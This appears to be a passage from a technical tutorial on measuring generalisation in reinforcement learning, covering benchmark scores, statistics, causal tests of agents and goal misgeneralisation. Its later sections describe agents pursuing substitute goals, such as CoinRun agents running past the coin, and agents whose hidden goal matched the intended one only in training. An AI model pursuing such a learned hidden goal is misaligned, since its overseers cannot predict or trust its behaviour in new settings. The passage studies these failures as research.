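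The comparison covers three main methods. DreamerV3 learns a model of the environment and uses its predictions to improve the policy. cRSSM adds the context to that model, and cMask also learns when to reduce the context's influence. The table gives the results for each method on one track with three opponents. Progress is the share of the lap completed, and collisions are the number of laps out of 50 that ended in a crash with another car.

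| Method | Progress, familiar | Progress, new | Change | Collisions, familiar | Collisions, new | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DreamerV3 | 0.62 | 0.53 | −15% | 15.0 | 19.1 | +27% |
| cRSSM | 0.64 | 0.55 | −15% | 3.7 | 10.5 | +186% |
| cMask | 0.54 | 0.49 | −9% | 12.8 | 14.9 | +16% |

Judged by percentage change, cMask generalises best on both progress and collisions. But against unfamiliar opponents it made the least progress, and cRSSM had the fewest collisions even though its collisions rose by 186%. These figures favour cRSSM for a car that will face unfamiliar opponents.

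One published percentage also looks wrong. Moustafa and Dusparic report a −0.65% change in progress for DreamerV3 on the other track with a single opponent, but its average scores of 0.5515 and 0.5255 imply −4.7%. With that correction, cMask has the smallest loss of progress in three of the four set-ups instead of two, although cMask also made the least progress of the three methods in the corrected set-up.

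The comparison excludes overtaking because a new context can change how hard overtaking is, for instance when an opponent drives faster than the agent. That is a good reason, but it also applies to the measures that remain. A slower car ahead is easier to run into, so some of the change in collisions may come from the opponents rather than a failure to generalise.

Overtaking would also have produced absurd percentages. On one track, DreamerV3's average number of overtakes rose from 0.008 to 0.4096, an increase of about 5,000%. (The figure 0.4096 appears for the other track as well, so it may be a copying error.)

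### Ratios and their references

In the water shop's high-cost year, the two policies' profits differ by 10, but their ratios to the best policy's profit differ by 1. In the busy year, the profits differ by 60 and the ratios by 0.3. The high-cost year has the least money at stake but the most influence on the average ratio, because the best policy's profit that year is close to zero. Dividing each policy's total test profit by the best policy's total reverses the ranking given by the average ratio, with 0.75 for large orders and 0.63 for small ones.

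Dividing by a negative reference score gives worse policies higher ratios. If the best possible policy scores −10 and another scores −20, the second has a ratio of 2 and appears twice as good. If the tested policy can beat the reference, as IPPO beat MABIM's hindsight policy, a ratio of 1 is not the best possible result.

Dividing by the score of a standard algorithm causes similar trouble. Researchers who use the Procgen games often divide each score by PPO's. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, found that a few games then dominate the average. They recommend scaling between an estimated minimum and maximum for each game:

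$$\frac{J - J_{\min}}{J_{\max} - J_{\min}}$$

Scaling scores between a lower and an upper bound works with negative returns, but the result depends on the two bounds. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, 2026) compares 14 ways of choosing training terrain for five simulated four-legged robots. To average across robots, it sets the worst method on each robot to 0 and the best to 1. On mild terrain, success rates ranged from 0.2% to 34.1% on one robot and from 14.1% to 17.9% on another. After scaling, a gap of about 4 percentage points on the second robot counts as much as a gap of about 34 on the first. The paper's main results avoid this problem by comparing methods on one robot at a time.

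### The worst contexts

The worst-context score depends on only one context, which may be one where no policy can do well. At the water shop, both policies earn their lowest profit when purchase costs are high, but even the best policy would earn only 10 there. In a maze with no route to the goal, every policy scores zero, so the worst-context score cannot separate good policies from bad ones if the test includes such a maze. The score also tends to fall as the designer adds contexts, which makes it hard to compare between benchmarks of different sizes.

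Averaging over the worst fraction α of the contexts is more stable. With n contexts sorted from the lowest return $J_{(1)}$ to the highest, and m = αn rounded up to a whole number, the score is

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} J_{(k)}$$

CVaR stands for conditional value at risk, a term from finance. *No Regrets* applies it to 10,000 random levels, after removing any that are impossible to solve. The agent plays each level ten times, and the evaluators pick out the levels where it did worst. They then run the agent on those levels again and report only the new results.

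The second run matters because some levels score badly only by chance. Gilewicz and colleagues give an example in which an agent has a true success rate of 0.5 in all of 2,000 levels and plays each one four times. It fails all four attempts in about 6% of levels and succeeds exactly once in another 25%. The worst quarter therefore contains only levels with zero or one success, and its average success rate is 0.19 instead of 0.5. To remove this bias, they run every level twice, rank the levels on one run and score them on the other, then swap the runs and repeat.

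The score measures a policy's performance on its own worst quarter of the sampled contexts, so two policies' scores can come from different sets of levels. The score also depends on how the designer sampled the contexts, and dangerous conditions missing from the sample have no effect on it.

### The gym-invmgmt protocol

Barati and Hu use a ratio score in a broader inventory test than MABIM's two demand experiments. The 22 core scenarios of gym-invmgmt combine two supply networks, four kinds of demand, two treatments of unmet demand, and customer goodwill that either stays fixed or responds to stockouts. The four kinds of demand are stationary demand, a volatile 30-day series from real Walmart sales, demand with a trend and seasons, and demand with a trend, seasons and a sudden shock. Each method runs through every scenario with 10 random seeds, for 220 episodes.

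The main learned policies are trained on one supply network, with demand, goodwill and the treatment of unmet demand redrawn at random for every episode. They are then tested on all the scenarios for that network without retraining. Most of these scenarios resemble training conditions, so the benchmark mainly tests whether one policy can handle many different conditions rather than unfamiliar ones.

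A method's score is its profit as a percentage of a clairvoyant planner's profit, averaged over scenarios. The table's second column shows whether a method is informed about the demand conditions or blind to them.

| Method | Access | Stationary (4 scenarios) | Non-stationary (10) | Goodwill (8) | All 22 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Stochastic programming | Informed | 97 | 99 | 89 | 95 |
| Stochastic programming | Blind | 92 | 61 | 58 | 66 |
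| PPO-Transformer | Informed | 74 | 77 | 71 | 75 |
| Residual RL | Informed | 87 | 68 | 73 | 73 |
| (s, S) rule | Blind | 86 | 51 | 61 | 61 |
| DAgger-B | Blind | 95 | 33 | 59 | 53 |
| SAC | Informed | −13 | 35 | 73 | 40 |

Stochastic programming generates several possible futures, finds the orders that do best across them, places the first order and repeats the process in the next period. PPO-Transformer uses PPO to train a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. Residual RL learns corrections to a base-stock rule. SAC (soft actor-critic) is another standard learning algorithm. Its negative score under stationary demand means that it lost money on average relative to the reference.

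DAgger-B, which learns by imitating an expert's decisions, scored 95% under stationary demand but only 33% under non-stationary demand. Barati and Hu attribute the fall to the change in demand. The fall is not by itself evidence of a severe failure to generalise, because non-stationary demand is harder for any method without a forecast. The blind stochastic program, which does not learn from demonstrations, also fell, from 92% to 61%. DAgger-B lost about twice as many points, so imitation probably explains part of its fall. Its 33% is an average across scenarios, and it performed acceptably on the recorded Walmart sales but badly under trends, seasons and shocks.

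Under non-stationary demand without goodwill, informed stochastic programming averages 99%, about one percentage point below perfect foresight, so PPO-Transformer's 23-point shortfall there is almost entirely avoidable. The table gives no comparable score for blind methods, so how much of DAgger-B's shortfall was avoidable is unknown. In the goodwill scenarios, the clairvoyant planner used as the reference may not have found the most profitable plan.

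The scores also do not include computing time. The informed stochastic program took 7.7 seconds per 30-period episode, compared with 0.23 seconds for PPO-Transformer. This difference could matter to a retailer with many thousands of products.

### Why access to forecasts needs its own column

Informed PPO-Transformer scores 75%, which is higher than blind stochastic programming (66%) but 20 points lower than informed stochastic programming. The first comparison alone could lead readers to conclude that learning beats planning, when the learned policy simply had better information. Barati and Hu report no result for a blind PPO-Transformer, so their results don't show how much of the informed version's 75% depends on the extra information.

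The same information can also help some methods much more than others. It added 29 points for stochastic programming, 14 for a newsvendor rule and less than 1 for a rule that smooths past demand. A simpler planner that used the forecast but prepared only for the average future reached just 58%. The informed stochastic program therefore did well because of both the forecast and the way it plans for uncertainty.

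For SAC, the informed version scored 20 points lower than the blind one. Extra information cannot lower the best achievable return, since a policy can ignore it. But Barati and Hu trained the two versions separately, and the informed one performed poorly on one of the supply networks. For learned methods, the gap between informed and blind versions reflects both the value of the information and the luck and difficulty of training. To separate these effects, a designer would have to train each version several times.

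### Rankings that change with the workload

Even when methods have the same information, their ranking can depend on the context. *When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studies a web service that runs as several identical copies. A controller adds copies when traffic rises and removes them when it falls. The rule-based controller targets 70% processor use. The six learned controllers were each trained five times on traffic that wanders at random, then tested on that workload and five others.

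The table gives the average number of violations, which occur when the service is too slow or returns too many errors.

| Traffic | Rule | PPO | SAC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Constant | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Variable (used in training) | 10.8 | 12.6 | 1.9 |
| Bursty | 30.0 | 13.7 | 8.1 |
| Flash (traffic briefly triples) | 15.0 | 19.1 | 18.9 |

Zhang and colleagues rank five methods, leaving out two learned controllers that failed almost completely. The rule ranks last under bursty traffic, where every learned controller in the ranking had far fewer violations. However, methods with the same score can receive different ranks. The rule ranks first under constant traffic, although PPO and SAC also had no violations, and SAC ranks fourth under steadily rising traffic, where it again had none.

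According to the paper's summary, the rule performs worse than the best learned controllers under flash traffic, but in the results it had the fewest violations of the five controllers. That lead is uncertain because PPO's count varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of 17.8. The absolute counts are also doubtful. The paper defines a violation as a step that misses the target, so an episode of 240 steps can have at most 240 violations, but some counts reach 989.

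The methods rank differently again on cost. The rule was the cheapest of the five on every workload. Under bursty traffic, PPO had 54% fewer violations than the rule but cost 24% more, so the better choice depends on what a violation costs the business. One of the excluded controllers was even cheaper, but it ran a single copy of the service regardless of traffic, which caused hundreds of violations on most workloads.

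The four-legged robots' scores also depend on context. On three of the five robots, the training method that did best on random terrain was not the best on terrain types held out from training. On one robot, two methods had similar success rates on mild random levels, at 60.1% and 59.0%, but succeeded on 42.8% and 30.1% of the held-out levels. Results from the random levels alone would have given a designer little reason to prefer the first method.

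### How many training runs

A training seed fixes the random choices made during training, while an evaluation seed fixes the randomness of the test, such as each day's demand. The 10 seeds in gym-invmgmt are evaluation seeds, and Barati and Hu trained many of their learned policies only once per network. Their results are good evidence of how those particular policies perform, but little evidence of what the algorithms would produce if trained again.

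If the scores of n training runs have a standard deviation of s, the standard error of their mean is $s/\sqrt{n}$. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls a result from one seed "an anecdote". A result from a few seeds may not be much more reliable. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, ran 20 seeds in each of eight environments. The 95% confidence interval averaged about ±90% of the mean score with 2 seeds, ±40% with 3 and ±22% with 5. In two environments, the first three runs agreed by chance, so the interval was narrower with 3 seeds than with 20.

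The number of runs needed depends on the question. *Position* (2024), a critique of benchmarking in reinforcement learning, needed more than 100 seeds per algorithm and environment to get intervals 0.1 wide on a scale of roughly 0 to 1. In *Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026), about 10 pairs of runs were enough to detect a 10-percentage-point difference in final success on a small grid-world task. Detecting the same difference with a yes-or-no verdict on whether each agent had "acquired" the task would have taken about 100 pairs. The verdict depends on whether a score crosses a threshold, so a small chance variation in the test can flip it, and evaluation noise made up 76% of the variation in verdicts.

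To summarise runs over many tasks, Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean of all K scores, sorted from lowest to highest:

$$\text{IQM} = \frac{2}{K}\sum_{k=K/4+1}^{3K/4} x_{(k)}$$

A single outlier can distort the mean, and the median would not change even if nearly half the tasks scored zero. The interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the scores, is a compromise, but it can hide failures to generalise. Suppose a policy always succeeds in 16 contexts and always fails in 4. Its mean is 0.8, but its interquartile mean over the 20 contexts is 1, because all four failures are in the discarded bottom quarter. Benad and colleagues avoid this by averaging over contexts first and then taking the interquartile mean. Reporting the average of the lowest quarter alongside the interquartile mean would also reveal the failures.

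Agarwal and colleagues compute confidence intervals with a stratified bootstrap. They randomly resample the existing runs, with replacement and separately for each task, and recalculate the score. They repeat this thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the recalculated scores as the interval. With only three runs per task, the intervals are too narrow.

A non-significant difference does not show that two methods are equally good. Gilewicz and colleagues put a method in the "top group" if it is not significantly worse than the best one. On one robot, this rule admitted a method with 70.3% success and a standard deviation of 26.4 points, but excluded one with 90.2% success and a standard deviation of 0.7. The first method qualified because its results varied too much to show that it was worse. Reporting an interval for the difference between two methods would show how far apart they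 might be.

### Contexts are samples too

The usual bootstrap resamples the training runs but keeps the tasks fixed. Its interval shows how much the score might change if someone retrained the agents and tested them on the same tasks. When Agarwal and colleagues resampled the Atari games as well as the runs, the intervals became much wider. A claim about generalisation usually concerns contexts beyond the ones in the test, so it needs an interval that comes from resampling the contexts as well as the runs.

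Reveron-Fonseca gives a formula that separates the sources of error. For $n_s$ training seeds, $n_c$ contexts and $n_r$ test episodes per context, the variance of the average score is

$$\text{Var} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{n_s} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed×context}}}{n_s n_c} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}{n_s n_c n_r} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{context}}}{n_c}$$

The first term reflects differences between training runs. The second arises because runs may differ in which contexts they handle well, and the third reflects randomness within episodes. The last arises because some contexts are harder for every run. It applies only to claims about new contexts, and adding seeds does not reduce it.

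Suppose the four standard deviations, in the order of the formula, are 10, 10, 30 and 20 percentage points. With 10 seeds, 20 contexts and 10 episodes per context, the standard error is 3.3 points for a claim about those 20 contexts and 5.6 for a claim about new ones. Training 100 agents instead of 10 would reduce the standard error for new contexts only to 4.6. Testing the same 10 agents in 200 contexts would reduce it to 3.5, usually with much less computation, because a test episode takes far less than a training run.

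Testing every method in the same contexts removes the effect of shared difficulty from a comparison, but some contexts may still suit one method better than another. The large-order policy earned 60 more than the small-order policy in the busy year but 20 and 10 less in the other two, an average lead of 10. If the three years are a random sample of the years the shop might face, that lead has a standard error of about 25, even though every profit in the table is exact. We would need to test more years to tell which policy earns more on average.

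## What the scores reveal about the learned policy

A policy can do well in a new context for several reasons, and the score doesn't show which one applies. Suppose four agents have trained at the newspaper kiosk with an average demand of 100, and a tester raises the average to 140. All four earn within 1% of the best possible profit:

- The estimator works out the mean and spread of demand from recent days and calculates the best order, 157 copies.
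- The overstocker always orders 150 copies.
- The multiplier orders 1.17 times recent average demand, which is 164 copies. Its designer built in the scaling, as Yang and colleagues did for MABIM's agents, so it only had to learn the number 1.17.
- The fixed-order agent always orders 117 copies. It works in a small kiosk with room for 118, so the shift raises its best possible order by a single copy.

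Three further tests, all in a kiosk with plenty of room, distinguish them. The table gives each agent's daily regret, assuming that the mean and spread can be inferred exactly from recent demand.

| Agent | Original test, mean 140 | Mean 60 | Mean 100, spread doubled | Mean 140, plenty of room |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Estimator | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overstocker | 4 | 124 | 8 | 4 |
| Multiplier | 3 | 3 | 11 | 3 |
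| Fixed-order agent | 8 | 58 | 11 | 142 |

A tester can identify the overstocker from its score when demand falls, and the fixed-order agent from its score when there is extra room. The multiplier is harder to tell from the estimator, because a regret of 11 takes about a year of sales to measure reliably. A tester who also records the agents' orders will notice the difference much sooner. When the spread doubles, the estimator raises its order from 117 copies to 134, while the multiplier still orders around 117.

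### When no policy can do well everywhere

Low scores can be just as ambiguous. Irpan and Song (2019) argue in *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization* that a single policy should be optimal in all of a benchmark's training and test tasks. Supervised learning meets this condition automatically, since a picture of a dog still shows a dog when its brightness changes. Changing the background of a video game usually doesn't change the best action either.

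A simulated robot often observes only the positions and velocities of its joints at one moment, which don't reveal how fast it is accelerating. When gravity changes, a policy with only these observations and no memory can't distinguish strong gravity from weak, so it can't act optimally in both.

In the kiosk example, suppose mean demand is 60, 100 or 140 with equal probability, and the agent has to choose one order without knowing which. The best order is 137 copies, with an average profit of 693. An agent that knew the mean would average 744. Even a perfectly trained blind agent therefore has an average regret of 51, and it would be wrong to blame the learning algorithm for it.

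Irpan and Song accept that a policy with a good average score may be all a designer needs. They worry that the best policy for a few training contexts may differ from the best policy for the whole family, in which case the benchmark partly measures memorisation. Letting the policy see or infer the context solves this but changes the set of policies the agent can learn.

An extreme toy case from Biedenkapp rewards the agent only if its action differs from the context (an exclusive or, XOR). If context 0 occurs 90% of the time, an agent that cannot see the context can average a reward of 0.9 by always choosing action 1, but it fails every time in context 1.

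Memory can make this task possible. If the two contexts are equally likely and the context stays fixed for ten steps, an agent that sees and remembers its rewards can guess once and then act correctly, for an expected total of 9.5 out of 10. A score of 5 would then show that this agent had failed to learn, but it is the best expected score for an agent without memory.

Whether a benchmark satisfies unchanged optimality also depends on what counts as a context. Irpan and Song point out that a designer can safely treat each random seed as a separate task if the seed sets only the starting state, because the best policy for the original problem is then also the best for each seed. At the kiosk, however, a seed would fix every day's demand. The best policy for a known seed would be the oracle that earns 800 a day, and no policy can match it without knowing the seed.

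### When the hidden context adds little

A benchmark can also hide a context that the agent hardly needs to infer. If the water shop always orders 25 bottles a day, a growing pile of unsold bottles shows that average sales are below 25. The agent can then get from the current stock much of the information that a separate estimate of demand would provide.

Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?*, call the information that is still missing predictive headroom. They compare two ideal predictors of the next state. One sees the current state and action, and the other also sees the context. Headroom is the average advantage of the second predictor:

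$$\mathcal{I}_{\text{visited}} = \mathbb{E}_{(c,s,a)\sim d}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\left(p^c(\cdot \mid s,a)\,\|\,\bar p_d(\cdot \mid s,a)\right)\right]$$

Here $d$ is the distribution of contexts, states and actions in the collected data, and $p^c$ gives the probabilities of the next state in context $c$. The mixture $\bar p_d$ averages these probabilities over the contexts, weighting each by how often it occurs with that state and action. $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The result is in nats, the unit of information based on natural logarithms.

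To find out why headroom is low, Smirnov and colleagues calculate three quantities:

- Fixed variation compares the contexts across a fixed set of states and actions, giving each context its original probability.
- Matched variation keeps those probabilities but looks only at the states and actions that the agent visited.
- Visited headroom, the quantity in the formula, also takes into account what each visited state reveals about the context.

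The experiments used three simulated environments. In Wind, a hidden wind pushes an agent around a small walled grid. In Resistance, the agent's actions fail with a hidden probability of up to 0.9. In Attractor, a force pulls a moving point towards one of four hidden corners. The agents acted at random for 5,000 episodes in each setting.

| Environment | Fixed variation | Matched variation | Visited headroom |
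|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wind | 0.871 | 0.620 | 0.077 |
| Resistance | 0.062 | 0.059 | 0.055 |
| Attractor | 1.006 | 1.006 | 0.109 |

In Wind, the first fall, of 29%, occurs because the agent spends time beside walls that block the wind, where knowing the wind helps less. The second fall, of 88%, occurs mainly because the agent's position carries information about the wind. For example, an agent at the eastern wall has probably been blown there by an east-bound wind, so a predictor given the position already has much of that information.

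Resistance has little headroom for a different reason. Its contexts lead to similar next states from the start, almost regardless of which states the agent visits. In Attractor, the context matters a great deal at first. One of four equally likely corners pulls the point, so knowing which one provides ln 4, or about 1.39 nats, of information, and a single step can supply 1.006 nats. After a while, the point's position and velocity already reveal most of this information.

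The results of resetting the agent's state support this explanation. When Smirnov and colleagues moved the Wind agent to a random position and direction every 10 steps, without changing the wind, headroom rose from 0.078 to 0.411. Resetting it every 2 steps raised headroom to 0.723. In Attractor, resetting both position and velocity every 10 steps raised headroom from 0.112 to 0.473, but resetting only the position raised it to just 0.143, because the velocity still carried information about the force. The resets also changed which states the agent visited, so the whole increase can't be attributed to lost evidence about the wind or force.

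If headroom is low, a context-blind agent can do well without a special mechanism for inferring the context. A method that adds one may then bring little benefit, even if it works. Designers testing context inference in a library such as CARL could therefore measure the headroom before comparing methods.

Headroom measures how much information helps predict the next state, which can differ from how much it helps choose an action. In the small kiosk, knowing that average demand had risen to 140 would greatly improve a sales forecast but change the best order by only one copy. The reverse happens in the XOR task. When the context affects only the reward, headroom is zero even though the context completely determines the right action. Smirnov and colleagues limit their measure to cases where the reward rule stays the same.

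Their evidence also comes from random actions in three synthetic environments with known transition probabilities. They trained no policies. A trained agent would visit different states, so its headroom would have to be measured separately. They looked only one step ahead, while a planner may need accurate predictions for states the agent has rarely visited.

### Changing one thing at a time

An agent can use its own position as a memory. In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020) placed two agents in a wide corridor where a floor tile at the start showed whether the reward was on the left or the right at the far end. The agents could see only one tile around them. Both chose the correct side at least 97% of the time, although only one had an internal memory. The other apparently walked to the wall on the correct side and followed it to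 the end.

The experimenters pushed each agent to the opposite wall partway along the corridor. The agent with memory still reached the reward in 99.6% of runs. The other agent's success rate fell to 10.7% after one kind of tile and 0.4% after the other. The two agents' scores in the ordinary corridor were nearly the same, so they could not have revealed this difference.

Another experiment used a T-shaped maze with a reward pill at one end. During agent A's training, the pill was always on the left when the floor was sand and on the right when it was grass. Agent B trained with every combination of floor and pill position. In tests with a sand floor and the pill on the left, as in A's training, both agents went left with a probability of 0.996.

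The experimenters then placed the pill independently of the floor. Agent B still found a pill on the left with a probability of 0.996, but for agent A this fell to 0.536. The floor almost completely determined where A went but had little effect on B. Agent A had learned to use the floor, and its training never discouraged this because the floor and the pill always matched.

Moving a reward can also show where a policy fails. One agent trained in a square room with rewards throughout, and another with rewards only in the southern part. With the reward in the south, the first agent succeeded 98.8% of the time and the second 96.5%. When the experimenters moved the reward, the first agent did about equally well everywhere, but the second succeeded only 71% of the time in the west, 51% in the east and 23% in the north.

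In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) had applied the same idea to Amidar, an Atari game in which the player earns points by crossing the line segments of a grid while avoiding five enemies. They built a copy of the game that let them change one feature at a time. Their agents used an improved version of DQN and always started training games from the same position.

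In one test, the experimenters filled in one line segment before the game began. This left the player closer to finishing the level, but the agent's reward fell to about a tenth of its usual value. Agents also did very badly when they started from a different position. In both tests they mostly stood still, and many games ended before they crossed any segment.

Witty and colleagues trained a separate agent on each kind of change to check whether the altered games were simply harder. The figures below are percentages of the original agent's reward in the original game.

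| Change to the game | Specialist's reward |
|---|---:|
| One extra line segment | 94% |
| Random starting position | 90% |
| One to four segments already filled | 77% |
| One enemy moved along its path | 74% |
| One to four enemies removed | 14% |

The specialists' scores show that an agent could still earn most of the usual reward after the first four changes. The last result is odd, because removing enemies should make the game easier. That specialist probably did not learn well, so its score is a poor guide to how much the original agent could have earned with fewer enemies.

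More varied training improved performance in the altered games, where an agent that had begun each training game with 50 random actions earned nearly twice as much reward as the original agent. Training until the reward levelled off led to slightly worse performance in the altered games than stopping earlier. These results come from one game and one family of learning methods, but they show that a high score can depend on details of the starting state.

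Blüml and colleagues later looked for changes that make Atari games no harder for people, such as stopping all the cars in Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road. To get a human reference for 15 games, they recruited 128 people to practise a game, play it and then play a changed version. Across 17 games, all the learning agents they tested had lower average scores on the changed versions, though one method stayed above the level of human experts.

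Stopped cars make the road safer, so added difficulty is a less likely explanation for the drop in score. But they also produce a scene the agent has never seen, and the drop doesn't identify the shortcut each agent uses. To find the cause, a tester needs a more specific change, such as hiding the opponent's paddle in Pong.

Choosing these changes takes some insight. In the maze, the experimenters could see that the floor might matter, but Déletang and colleagues warn that finding the right hypothesis can be hard and laborious in more complex settings. They give no confidence intervals for their probabilities, but each estimate uses about 1,000 runs, so the largest differences are far too big to be due to chance.

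### Skilled pursuit of the wrong goal

Some agents fail a test while still acting skilfully. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) uses the term goal misgeneralisation for an agent that keeps its abilities in a new context but behaves as if it were pursuing a different reward. For example, an agent that crosses every gap and then runs past its target has misgeneralised its goal, whereas one that can no longer cross a gap has lost an ability.

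Their best-known example uses CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game as a test of generalisation to new levels. The levels differed in many ways, but the coin was always at the far right. Going to the coin and going right therefore earned the same reward in every level.

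Langosco and colleagues trained agents on these levels and then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still avoided obstacles and reached the end of the level, but they usually ignored the coin. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels made the agents ignore it much less often.

Because the coin had always been next to a wall, an agent might have learned to go to the wall rather than to go right. To test this, the experimenters made the wall passable. In all 114 cases where an agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept going right. But the agent's critic, the part of the program that estimates future reward during training, gave the highest value to positions just before the wall, so it had learned a different substitute for the coin than the policy had.

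An agent can also collect many coins without aiming for them. In a follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the standard agent might have done better only because it was better at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, examined a CoinRun agent's internal state and found signs that it did not represent the coin at all. When this internal state was used to decide when the agent should ask a supervisor for help, the agent tended to ask only after it had made a mistake.

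The amount of variety needed to prevent the problem depends on the task. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), CoinRun agents learned to find coins anywhere after training with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of each level. When Langosco and colleagues placed cheese within an upper-right region of a maze, agents kept heading for the corner until that region was quite large.

Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal test to distinguish a wrong goal from a lost ability. The test estimates whether an agent's path is more likely to come from a program optimising some reward or from a fixed rule for choosing actions. A policy has misgeneralised its goal if its reward is low and the first explanation is more likely. In a small grid world, the test gave a 99.99% probability of goal-directed behaviour for an agent that went to the old goal, and 6.7% for one that got stuck. The calculation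 soon becomes impractical as environments grow, because there are too many possible rewards to consider.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why a few informative training levels may not be enough. They call a level distinguishing if some policy that is best for the substitute goal does badly at the true one. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and a fraction α of training levels are distinguishing. A policy that pursues the substitute then loses at most α on average in training. If training stops within ε of the best average return, and

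$$\alpha \le \varepsilon$$

it can stop at such a policy. With 1% distinguishing levels, the loss is at most 0.01. But if every level in use is distinguishing, and pursuing the substitute costs more than 0.8 in each, the same policy loses more than 0.8.

Minimising the largest regret avoids this in theory. Because the agent in this model sees the level, some policy has zero regret in every level. Any policy whose largest regret is within ε of the minimum therefore has regret of at most ε in every level, including those that were rare in training. This guarantee covers only the levels the training process can choose from, and it assumes the reward is correct in all of them.

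Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared this approach with domain randomisation in three grid worlds. Agents trained with domain randomisation pursued the substitute goal until about 10% of the training levels were distinguishing in two of the worlds, and about 1% in the third. Methods that chose training levels by estimated regret usually needed fewer distinguishing levels. The most advanced one worked at every non-zero fraction tested, down to 1 in 100,000, when the experimenters gave it the true maximum return for each level.

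With estimated maximum returns, the same method did worse than domain randomisation in a game about collecting keys and opening chests. Agents rarely achieved high returns by chance in the distinguishing levels, so the method underestimated how much better they could do. Current methods therefore fall well short of the theoretical guarantee in complex tasks.

Goals can also depend on what an agent learned earlier. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find objects of a particular colour and shape in mazes. Some had one goal throughout, while others trained on one goal and then another. Brown and Young then placed 276 different pairs of objects in new mazes and recorded which object each agent reached first.

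They gave each object a score for each agent and modelled the probability of choosing A over B as

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{score}(A) - \text{score}(B))}}$$

Scores fitted to three quarters of the object pairs correctly predicted, for 89.73% of the remaining pairs, which object the agent would reach more often. The agents' choices were therefore fairly consistent, even though they had never had to choose between such objects in training. Agents often remained attracted to features of the first goal after training on the second, so their latest training task alone would not be enough to predict their behaviour.

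Shape usually influenced these agents more than colour, but Langosco and colleagues found the opposite in a similar test. Their agent had learned to reach a yellow line, and it then chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Which feature an agent follows seems to depend on details of the objects and the training, so it's risky to assume that one experiment's result will hold in another.

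### From tested contexts to untested ones

If a tester draws contexts at random, passing all of them puts a limit on how often the policy is likely to fail in others from the same distribution. For n contexts, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

This is 13.9% for 20 contexts, 3.0% for 100 and 0.3% for 1,000. These figures assume that each context gives a clear pass or fail. They also don't apply to contexts from a different distribution, where the four kiosk agents and the CoinRun agents behaved so differently.

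For such contexts, the tester must make assumptions about how the agent chooses its actions. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that the agent correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the tested environment and always chooses what it expects to work best. They then ask what its behaviour there implies about its choices in a new environment.

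Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. In the tested population, treatment 0 works for 40% of patients and treatment 1 for 60%. Now suppose a second drug gives every patient the same blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues construct two models of the patients that agree on all the data from the tested population but disagree about what happens next:

| | Treatment 0 works | Treatment 1 works |
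|---|---:|---:|
| Tested population, both models | 40% | 60% |
| With the second drug, first model | 20% | 80% |
| With the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% |

An agent that relies on the first model will choose treatment 1 for patients on the second drug, and one that relies on the second model will choose treatment 0. We can't tell which model an agent uses by observing it in the tested population. The data only limit its estimate of how treatment 1 compares with treatment 0, which could range from 80 percentage points better to 40 points worse.

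Data from more environments can narrow this range, especially if they include experiments on the features that will change. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if the agent knows which features will change but not how, an observer can't rule out any of its possible decisions.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) objects that these results assume the agent's goal is known, but an agent may have learned a different goal that matched the intended one only in training. Bellot and colleagues consider this possibility in one example. If the AI's hidden measure of health agrees with the intended measure at least 90% of the time when the intended measure shows a healthy patient, the possible advantage of treatment 1 ranges from −64 to 82 points instead of −40 to 80. Without any assumption about how the two measures are related, the AI's behaviour puts no useful limits on that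 advantage.

More encouragingly, *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) proves that any agent with low regret under every shift in a large enough set must have learned an approximate causal model, a description of which features affect which others. The model is exact if the agent is optimal. The set has to be much more varied than a few changes in average demand. The multiplier would do well in many tests of that kind without having learned how the spread of demand affects the best order.

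A tester who knows how a task works can sometimes make a prediction from a single test. Suppose the tester knows the kiosk's profit formula and knows that the overstocker will always order 150 copies. Each customer added to average demand raises the best achievable profit by 8 and cannot lower the profit from a fixed order, so regret can rise by at most 8 for each added customer. The overstocker's regret was 4 at an average demand of 140, so it can't exceed 164 at 160, where the actual figure is 64. The test at 140 would not guarantee such a limit for a neural network that might suddenly order 20 copies when average demand passes 150.
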